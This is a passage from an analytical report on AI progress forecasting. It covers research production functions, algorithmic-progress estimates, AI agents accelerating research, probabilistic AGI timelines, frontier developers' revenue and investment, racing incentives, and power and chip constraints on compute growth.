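The percentage rate at which a field improves its methods eventually depends only on how fast its research budget grows, not on the budget's size. A field that spends a constant $100 billion a year will eventually improve more slowly than one whose annual budget starts at $1 million and keeps tripling. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of effective compute is proportional to that rate. If the time horizon is a power of effective compute, as the two families of models suggest, its growth rate is proportional too.

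Suppose inputs have been tripling every year and then grow only 1.3 times a year. The equation uses logarithmic growth rates, which are 1.10 for tripling and 0.26 for growth of 1.3 times. Dividing one by the other gives 0.24, so progress slows to about a quarter of its former rate. Comparing the ordinary percentages, 200% and 30%, would wrongly suggest a fall to 15%. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months. If we take that as the pace that tripling inputs buys, slower growth has these effects:

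| Yearly growth of inputs | Rate of progress | Time for the time horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 100% | 7 months |
| 2 times | 63% | 11 months |
| 1.5 times | 37% | 19 months |
| 1.3 times | 24% | 29 months |

The slowdown would take several years to have its full effect. Training compute would grow more slowly immediately, but experiments would still be plentiful for a while relative to the difficulty of the remaining ideas. With λ set to 1, methods would improve at 58% of the old rate after one year, 37% after three and 30% after five. Whitfill and colleagues leave out this transition because it takes only months when inputs grow as fast as they have recently, but it is too long to leave out when inputs grow 1.3 times a year.

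Their main equation also leaves out people. In an appendix they replace E with a combination of experimental compute and research labour, in which labour has the exponent α (alpha) and compute has 1 − α. The growth rate of A then depends on a weighted average of the two inputs' growth. For OpenAI they take α to be 0.67 and λ ÷ β to be 0.95, both from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They also use an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6 times a year. If staff kept growing at that rate while compute growth fell from 3 times to 1.3 times a year, progress would fall to 37% of its former rate instead of 24%. Hiring would offset part of the slowdown, but it can't replace the missing training compute.

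### Do ideas get harder to find?

The best evidence that β is positive comes from outside AI. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared the rate of progress in several industries with the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Transistor density on chips had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity had fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

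The chip figures fit the steady-growth result well. For four decades, research effort grew about 7% a year and chip density about 35% a year. Progress continued as ideas got harder to find because the industry kept adding researchers. But the chip figures test the result at only one rate of input growth, so we can't tell from them what would have happened to Moore's law if the industry had stopped adding researchers in 1990.

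In surveys in 2016 and 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much less progress there would have been in a past decade with only half as much of one input, such as researcher effort, funding or work on training data. An answer of 50% means that progress is proportional to the input. The typical answer for researcher effort was lower, which suggests diminishing returns.

These answers are hard to use in a forecast, because halving the amount of an input is different from halving its growth. Under the production function with λ set to 1, a field whose only input grows 10% a year would lose about 38% of a decade's progress if it had half as much throughout. If the input tripled every year, the field would lose only 6%, because halving the input would put it less than eight months behind. A participant who thought of the number of researchers and one who thought of compute could therefore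 give very different answers and both be right. Participants also had to judge a hypothetical past, and most had presumably never managed a research budget.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay from slower compute growth using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that extra compute helps less as models grow, as their data weakly suggested, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

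These dates depend on the assumption that compute limits research and labour doesn't. If AI agents could do enough research to make up for slower compute growth, the delays would be shorter. The forecast is also becoming harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

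### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much capabilities improved, working out how much effective compute that would require, and removing the growth in actual compute. The remainder is the contribution of better methods. Whitfill and colleagues used this method to estimate a rate of 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), placed models and tests on one common scale of capability and estimated about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $60 million this year would cost $10 million next year.

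Patel and Han (2026) measured progress directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models on different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. This figure is low partly because they studied only pretraining, used only public methods, and limited their runs to 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model takes. Patel and Han also think many design improvements are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit they couldn't measure with small runs.

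Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth at Anthropic in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25. A 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations would have used about five times as much compute as GPT-4, which is growth of only about 50% a year.

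According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out a large second stage of training. But the claim is qualified by the word "most", and commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest Claude models may well have used more.

Kaplan's account and Ho's estimate are easier to reconcile than they look. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent progress came from compute and half from software. Ho's sixfold rate is consistent with that if training compute grew four or five times a year, as outsiders believed. Kaplan says that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude. If they overestimated it by the same factor for every model, their estimate of compute growth would still be right. If they overestimated it more for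 newer models, they credited compute with progress that came from better methods, and software progress at Anthropic was faster than we would calculate by subtracting compute's contribution from total progress. Finding out how much faster would require the company's training records.

### Do better methods need more compute?

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his figures don't necessarily undermine AI forecasts based on spending on chips. They would if algorithmic progress needed only talented people, but a developer can spend little on the final training run and a great deal on the experiments that made it cheap. OpenAI and the two Chinese developers with public accounts used most of their research compute outside final runs.

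Budgets give a rough idea of how much experiments matter. If research output is modelled as labour times compute, each raised to a power, a company that gets the most research for its money divides its budget in proportion to the exponents. In 2025 Anthropic spent at least $3.2 billion on experiments and other preparatory work and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else, which implies an exponent for compute of at least 0.52. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for MiniMax and Z.ai. These exponents are higher than the 0.33 implied by Ho and Whitfill's figure for labour and the 0.45 in a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The calculation assumes that companies know what their experiments are worth, which may not be true of a company that buys chips out of fear of its rivals.

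Some algorithmic progress also depends on compute because a new method may work better in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But they might be only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale, in which case the rest of the gain came from buying more compute. Davidson expects the correction for scale to be small if companies measure progress every few months, since compute doesn't grow much in that time.

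This evidence doesn't settle how much progress would slow if experimental compute stopped growing. Labour, compute and data have all risen together, so their effects are hard to separate using historical data. Ho and Whitfill conclude that existing estimates rest on weak data and doubtful models, and that researchers should run experiments. For instance, a company could give similar teams different compute allowances for six months and compare what they discover. Until someone runs such an experiment, it seems safest to assume that finding better methods depends substantially on experimental compute, and to distrust any precise exponent.

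### AI agents as research labour

Developers can add AI agents much faster than they can train researchers. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 how often its agents finished research tasks without human help, sorting the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
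|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The percentages cover work that people chose to hand over, so it doesn't follow that agents could do 46% of all research. The percentages may also understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder tasks in October than in March.

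OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, comparable to a well-paid engineer's salary. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so the real cost is lower. Spending also doesn't measure the value of an agent's work, because failed tasks use compute too.

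The agents' uneven abilities limit how much they speed up research as a whole. Chan and colleagues divide the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. If agents made half of this work ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, a project would take 55% of its former time, so it would go only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly warns that, with so many possible bottlenecks, overall progress probably won't rise as fast as the company's measures of agent use.

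METR, an outside investigator, concluded in a November 2026 report that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the previous twelve months as in the twelve before, and that AI was the main reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from this result to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the report.

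AI capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If each supplies half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute hasn't sped up, labour must rise four- to ninefold, the square of that range. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, and Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the increase at about twelvefold.

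The weak point in this calculation is the assumption about experimental compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute so they can test all their new ideas. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Anthropic's compute spending has risen steeply. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's is growing threefold a year, although this spending also covers serving customers.

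Another possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 is a one-time gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak then to have caused it. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration of the whole frontier to April of that year. Outsiders can't rule this explanation out, because METR's reasons for crediting AI are in the redacted part of its report, along with most of the evidence its investigators found most informative. Even on Tadepalli's figures, AI agents have become a substantial research input.

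If AI contributes enough to research, progress could become self-reinforcing, with better AI helping to produce still better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs this feedback against diminishing returns and finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which favours acceleration. But compute may still limit progress. On Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, doubling research labour with a fixed stock of chips makes methods only about 1.6 times as efficient in the long run. If better methods only let a company run proportionally more agents, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. For progress to accelerate, the agents would also have to become better researchers.

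### From research inputs to a date for AGI

Nobody knows how much progress AGI requires, so knowing that inputs will grow tenfold isn't enough to predict when it will arrive. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate the probability of AGI without knowing how much progress it requires. He asked what someone should believe if they knew when AI research began and how much effort had gone into it, but not how close it seemed to success. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

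Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every failure is evidence that the chance is small. If the first trial had a 1 in N chance and n trials have failed, then:

chance of AGI within the next m trials = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Counting each year since 1956 as a trial gives 64 failures by 2020. With N at 300, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. Davidson chose N by looking at how often ambitious research fields reach their central aims, among other comparisons, and considered values from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. The chance is 9% with N at 100 and 1.5% with N at 1,000.

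To account for resources, Davidson redefined a trial as a 1% increase in the total research effort so far, or in the compute used to develop a system, so a year of fast growth contains many trials. If a field has N at 1,000 and 500 failed trials so far, and its total effort grows by about 10% a year, the next decade contains 100 trials and the chance of AGI is 6%. With growth of 22% a year, there are 200 trials and the chance is 12%. Each trial requires 1% more effort or compute than the one before, so this method assumes diminishing returns, much like the production function. After combining several versions, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

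The conversion from trials to a probability is the weakest step. N comes from comparisons with other fields, so more data on AI spending can't improve it. The choice of input matters just as much. If Kaplan is right that training compute has contributed less than methods, measuring trials by training compute would count few trials at Anthropic in a year of rapid progress. The method also excludes, by design, how well AI works. It counts 2026, like 1974, as another failure that lowers the odds, even though agents at OpenAI now finish nearly half of the shorter research tasks people give them.

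## Why progress attracts more money

The 2015 survey of research questions for beneficial AI described a "virtuous cycle" in which commercial success draws money into research. Company accounts now make it possible to check each step. When a developer releases a better model, customers use it more and pay more for it. This raises the company's revenue and value, so investors supply new capital, which the company spends on compute and staff to produce an even better model. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best test of this cycle because Google and Meta can fund AI research from advertising even if few people buy their models.

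### The loop at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies' growth usually appears in the press as run-rate revenue, which takes the revenue of a short period, such as a month, and extends it over a year. In billions of dollars:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 9 | about 20 |
| May 2026 | 47 | – |
| July 2026 | 65 | – |
| August 2026 | – | over 40 |
| End of September 2026 | 71 | about 50 |
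| End of October 2026 | 81 | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | about 50 |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue rose from about $29 billion to about $131 billion in less than twelve months. Anthropic's figures for the end of 2025 and July 2026 come from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the data vendor Sacra. Its May figure comes from Fortune (2026), and its October figure from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The September figure is the October figure minus the $10 billion rise during that month reported in TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). For OpenAI, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) covers the period up to August, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, covers the autumn.

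Anthropic's numbers are more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion annualized, which is slightly below its run rate at the end of September, as expected when revenue is rising. Outsiders can't do the same check for OpenAI, which is still private and declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected earlier press reports.

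A developer's revenue growth depends on how good its models are compared with its rivals' models. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to several Claude models that people disliked and a strong competitor from OpenAI, though summer may also have reduced demand. In the autumn, OpenAI's revenue stood still for two months, while Anthropic's run rate grew by $10 billion in October alone. OpenAI's stall was partly due to customers being unimpressed by its new model GPT-6.2, but that model came out only in November, so it can hardly explain the whole stall. A developer can therefore improve its models and gain nothing if a rival improves faster. For the field as a whole, better models would stop bringing in more money only if customers found that cheaper or older models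 did their work well enough.

Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year at the end of October, but it depends heavily on a few of them. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan, and nearly half of all its revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models. If one of these three companies favoured its own models, Anthropic's revenue could fall even if Claude's quality stayed the same.

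Revenue pays for research only if some is left after the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, or $1.59 for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent 55 cents per dollar, and for the first time its operations brought in more cash than they used, by $3.9 billion. Anthropic's revenue can now pay for part of its research. OpenAI still needs investors to keep its research going. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss at $13.5 billion in the latest quarter.

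Investors have so far raised Anthropic's value roughly in line with its revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports a valuation of $965 billion in May, about 20 times the revenue run rate at the time. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November, which was between 18 and 19 times the October run rate. At that price, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling about 5% of itself. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) calls this the largest sum ever raised in an IPO. At a valuation of $300 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell more than a quarter of itself to raise the same amount.

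OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and its target valuation. But a failed round takes time to affect research. Forlini reports that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to spend $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, its reserves would last almost three years.

Companies also buy compute long before they have the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic's October prospectus listed $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, most of which it can't cancel. By November its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes, though the two totals may not cover the same contracts. About half of the larger sum is due by the end of 2030. That is roughly $110 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current run rate. These contracts keep compute arriving for a while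 after demand weakens, but they also commit some of the revenue the company hopes to earn.

Compute and staff then have to produce a better model. Adding more of them brings diminishing returns, and as OpenAI found in the autumn, a very large budget doesn't guarantee a model customers like. Anthropic hopes to strengthen the link between resources and better models by having AI do more of its research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of the company's business plan.

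The two developers' prospects also affect how much the hyperscalers build. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies in their capital expenditure table will spend $1,090 billion in 2027. Amazon accounts for $285 billion of this, a figure based partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to use several gigawatts of its Trainium chips. A stall at one developer can therefore affect other companies. Shares in the data center firm CoreWeave fell 12% on the day the reports of OpenAI's flat revenue reached the stock market.

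### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter use the hyperscalers' spending to infer what their managers must believe. A bakery with enough ovens for its customers replaces those that wear out but doesn't buy more. If it suddenly buys twice as many, and its owner is sensible, ovens must have become much more worthwhile, and we can estimate how much more from the size of the purchase. In the same way, companies that maximise their value would spend over a trillion dollars a year on data centers only if they thought AI capital had become far more productive.

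The model describes the output of the AI sector with a standard equation:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

Y is yearly output, K is the stock of capital and z is productivity. The exponent α, set at one third, measures capital's importance in production. A company keeps investing until one more dollar of capital only just earns its cost:

α × (z ÷ K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The left side is the extra output from that dollar. On the right, r is the return investors require, set at 15% a year, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, set at 25% because servers last about four years. The last dollar must therefore bring in 40 cents a year. If r and δ stay the same, the ratio of productivity z to capital K must too, so when productivity rises by a factor of B, the company wants B times as much capital.

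To find B, Wachter and Wachter assume that the spending of 2022, $155 billion, was just enough to replace worn-out equipment. The stock of AI capital was then 155 ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. They also simplify the timing. In the first year of the boom, companies replace what wears out and buy all the extra capital they want, which costs (B − 1 + δ) times the original stock. In each of the next three years they only replace what wears out of the larger stock, at a cost of δB times the original. Adding up the four years and solving for B gives:

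B = (total investment ÷ original stock + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + 3δ)

Investment from 2024 to 2027, including the estimate for 2027, totals $2,452 billion, so B = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75, or about 2.7. With a smaller jump in productivity, the investment would lose money.

The exact factor depends a lot on the inputs. None of the five companies has issued a formal forecast for 2027. If we stop at 2026 and adjust the formula to three years, the factor falls to about 2.0. It rises to 4.4 if half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI and that amount stayed constant afterwards. Actual spending has also risen every year instead of peaking in the first, and Wachter and Wachter expect that correcting for this would raise the factor. Although the exact factor is uncertain, the spending seems to make sense only if productivity in the sector at least doubles.

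The calculation also assumes that managers are right on average, that they invest only for profit, and that the return investors require stays the same. If that return fell from 15% to 10%, companies would want 22% more capital even if AI did not improve. Wachter and Wachter argue that the required return has more likely risen, because AI has made the future less certain.

### Why a bubble looks the same

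Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that investment data can't distinguish a real boom from a bubble, because a manager who wrongly believes that productivity has risen 2.7-fold will order the same chips as one who correctly believes it. Their example is the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers turned out to need.

If companies build for a 2.7-fold jump in productivity, the table of capital expenditure is the same whether productivity rises that much, by half, or not at all. The difference appears later, in the returns. In the model, if productivity rises by half, the last dollar of capital brings in 27 cents a year instead of 40. After 25 cents of wear, it earns 2% instead of the 15% that investors required. If productivity doesn't rise at all, the last dollar loses about 4% a year.

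In the model, the AI sector is only about 3% of the economy, so the 2.7-fold jump implied by the spending adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. Other economists' estimates are much lower. Daron Acemoglu, who worked from the tasks that AI could take over, calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% in ten years. The gap is a reason to take the possibility of a bubble seriously. But Acemoglu made his estimate before the revenue growth of 2026, when two AI companies more than quadrupled their revenue in a year. Such growth suggests that, unlike cable that nobody uses, AI is in demand.

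### How much investment would automation justify?

Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending to infer what those companies must believe. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, instead calculates how much it would be worth spending under given assumptions about technology.

The model has three stages. Money spent on chips, data centers and research first becomes effective compute. The amount of effective compute then determines what share of the tasks in the economy AI can do, and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Finally, these workers combine with people and other capital to produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the total value of people's consumption, with later consumption counting for less. Investing more brings automation sooner but leaves people with less to consume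 now, and expanding quickly costs extra.

A rough calculation, much simpler than GATE's, shows why automation can justify very large investments. Wachter and Wachter put the average output of a cognitive worker at $175,000 a year, so data centers that did the work of a million such people would produce $175 billion a year. If each dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year, as in their model, it would be worth spending up to about $440 billion on those data centers, ignoring electricity and other running costs. That is more than the five companies' total capital expenditure in 2025, and a million people are only a small fraction of the world's office workers.

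The planner in GATE has no rivals, can't go bankrupt and, in the basic version, knows exactly how much compute automation requires, so GATE isn't a forecast of what companies will do. Users can make the planner uncertain about the compute requirement, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment. They can also make the planner ignore part of the benefit of research, which brings it closer to the position of a real company, whose competitors may copy the discoveries it pays for. Both changes suggest that a purely commercial developer would spend less than the planner, although rivalry can increase spending.

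### Spending so as not to come second

Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion that only one can win, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If four of them spend $16 billion each, the fifth does best by spending $16 billion too. Together they spend $80 billion, although one of them would have won the market anyway. If all five agreed to spend only $1 billion each, each would still have a one in five chance. But the agreement would be hard to keep, because a company that secretly spent $5 billion would raise its chance to more than half.

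Now suppose that each loser also forfeits $50 billion of existing business, as a search engine might if people switched to a rival's chatbot. Each company then does best to spend $24 billion, although its expected winnings are only $20 billion. Together, the five spend $120 billion competing for a $100 billion market. Competing is still the better choice, because it leaves a company $44 billion worse off on average, while dropping out costs it $50 billion for certain.

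Executives have described their choices in similar terms. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was a higher risk for Meta. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. All three companies had large budgets to defend to investors and the public, so they may have exaggerated the danger of spending less.

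Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview for a December 2025 cover story, which Fortune later quoted, that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center, because a data center costs money. He also thought Anthropic's revenue might pass OpenAI's within a year, which it did. But by then Anthropic had also signed some of the largest compute contracts in the industry, so its pursuit of revenue is difficult to separate from its pursuit of compute.

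A company's response to disappointing returns can help show whether it invests for profit or out of rivalry. A company that invests only for profit should cut back, while one that fears coming second may spend more to catch up. OpenAI now expects to use more cash in 2026 than it had planned, even though its revenue is about 20% below target. That fits the rivalry explanation, but lower revenue also increases the cash it uses, and contracts signed in better times may leave it little room to cut spending.

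Governments have another reason to race, since a military advantage can be worth paying for even if it never earns revenue. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The US government opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Companies still supply most of the money, but governments can encourage them to spend more, for instance by speeding up permits for data centers or promising to buy what the companies build.

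Rivalry also makes spending weaker evidence about productivity. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that companies in a winner-take-all research race together invest more than they would if they cooperated. The five hyperscalers are building for overlapping markets, and each may be planning for a share that they can't all have. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor in 2027. The required jump in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, which started from a very small base. So each company must expect a large jump even if it also expects to win. But they can't all win, and some of the data centers may end up with too few customers.

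In research, the waste is repeated work. Developers keep their best methods secret, so several may pay for the same experiments. If five developers each spend $2 billion to discover the same training method, the field has spent $10 billion on one discovery. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may notice an error or find a better version. Still, a race can raise the field's research spending much faster than it raises the rate of progress.

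## What could slow or reverse the growth

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI estimates that together they used between 15% and 20% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Suppose they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

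share after n years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^n

| Years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

Epoch AI gives the last figure as about 80%. After six years the formula gives 112%, which is impossible, so from some point in the sixth year the two companies can grow only as fast as the total. The five largest frontier developers together would reach the limit sooner, in a little over three years if they start from about 40%.

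After that, developers could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's stock of chips quadrupled every year, which would eventually require yearly purchases to quadruple too. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to rise by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or about threefold, each year. Epoch AI says only that it would have to more than double. Spending would start at perhaps $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and two years of tripling would bring it to around 9%. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

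But even a flat budget would keep adding chips, so growth would slow rather than stop. Suppose the world's stock has just tripled from 1 unit to 3, with 2 units bought that year. If the budget then stays the same and chips improve by 30% a year, the next three years add 2.6, 3.4 and 4.4 units. The stock grows by 87%, then 60%, then 49%, if no chips are retired. Progress would slow, as the research production function implies, but it would continue.

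Epoch AI calls its calculation naive, and the growth rates are based on only a year or two of data. The limit could also take effect well before 84%, since other companies have reserved much of the remaining compute under long-term contracts.

### Chips, memory and power

The calculation also assumes that the world's stock keeps tripling. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply, expects much slower growth. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double the current level (reported in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). An earlier IEA analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected 950 terawatt-hours, with the AI-focused part tripling between 2025 and 2030.

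If electricity use by AI-focused data centers triples in five years, it grows by about 25% a year. Judging by OpenAI's data centers, the computation done per watt rises by about a third each year. At those rates, AI compute would multiply by about 1.7 each year, compared with a tripling in 2025. This conversion from electricity to compute is rough. For 2025, when AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity than the year before, it gives a doubling of compute, while Epoch AI counted a tripling. But the slowdown in the growth of electricity use, from 50% to 25% a year, doesn't depend on the conversion.

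The IEA expects this slowdown because suppliers can't keep up with demand. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts bottlenecks on a scale that runs up to six years, including those for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. In advanced packaging, manufacturers join a processor to stacks of very fast memory. Without this memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. The memory is also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

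The supply of power plants could also slow growth. Kitson reports that natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centers by 2030. A developer facing a long wait for a grid connection can install gas turbines on its own site, but the IEA calculates that a reliable supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center uses. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers have sold their advanced models years in advance. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* explains that only a few foundries can make the special alloys, coatings and blades for the hottest parts. Only about a fifth of the American projects with onsite gas that the IEA tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building.

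The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stalled in grid queues worldwide, including solar farms and batteries as well as data centers. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centers in the UK could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. These figures overstate demand, since many projects will never go ahead and data centers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first.

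The IEA estimates that new grid technology and more flexible connection rules, which make better use of existing lines, could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of the stalled projects connect in the near term. Grid operators have to plan for the few hours when demand peaks, so a data center that agrees to cut its power use in those hours may not have to wait for new lines. Such an agreement may suit research better than inference, because a developer can pause a training run for an hour more easily than it can turn away customers.

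More efficient software and chips also allow more AI work to be done with the same electricity supply. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Overall, the physical limits look likely to delay growth by several years. The IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030, once investment has relieved the bottlenecks.

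### Whether investors keep paying

Funding could run short much faster than turbines. Capital expenditure now consumes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, according to Epoch AI, and the IEA finds that data center investment has outgrown what companies can fund themselves. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the spending behind the IEA's November projection at $4 trillion. Companies must borrow much of this. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. That equals about 40% of the five hyperscalers' forecast capital expenditure, though some of the bonds presumably replace old debt.

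Borrowing makes a sudden stop more likely, because a company that borrows has to keep finding lenders, and they may all lose confidence in the same month. A company that invests its own profits can disappoint shareholders for years before it has to cut back.

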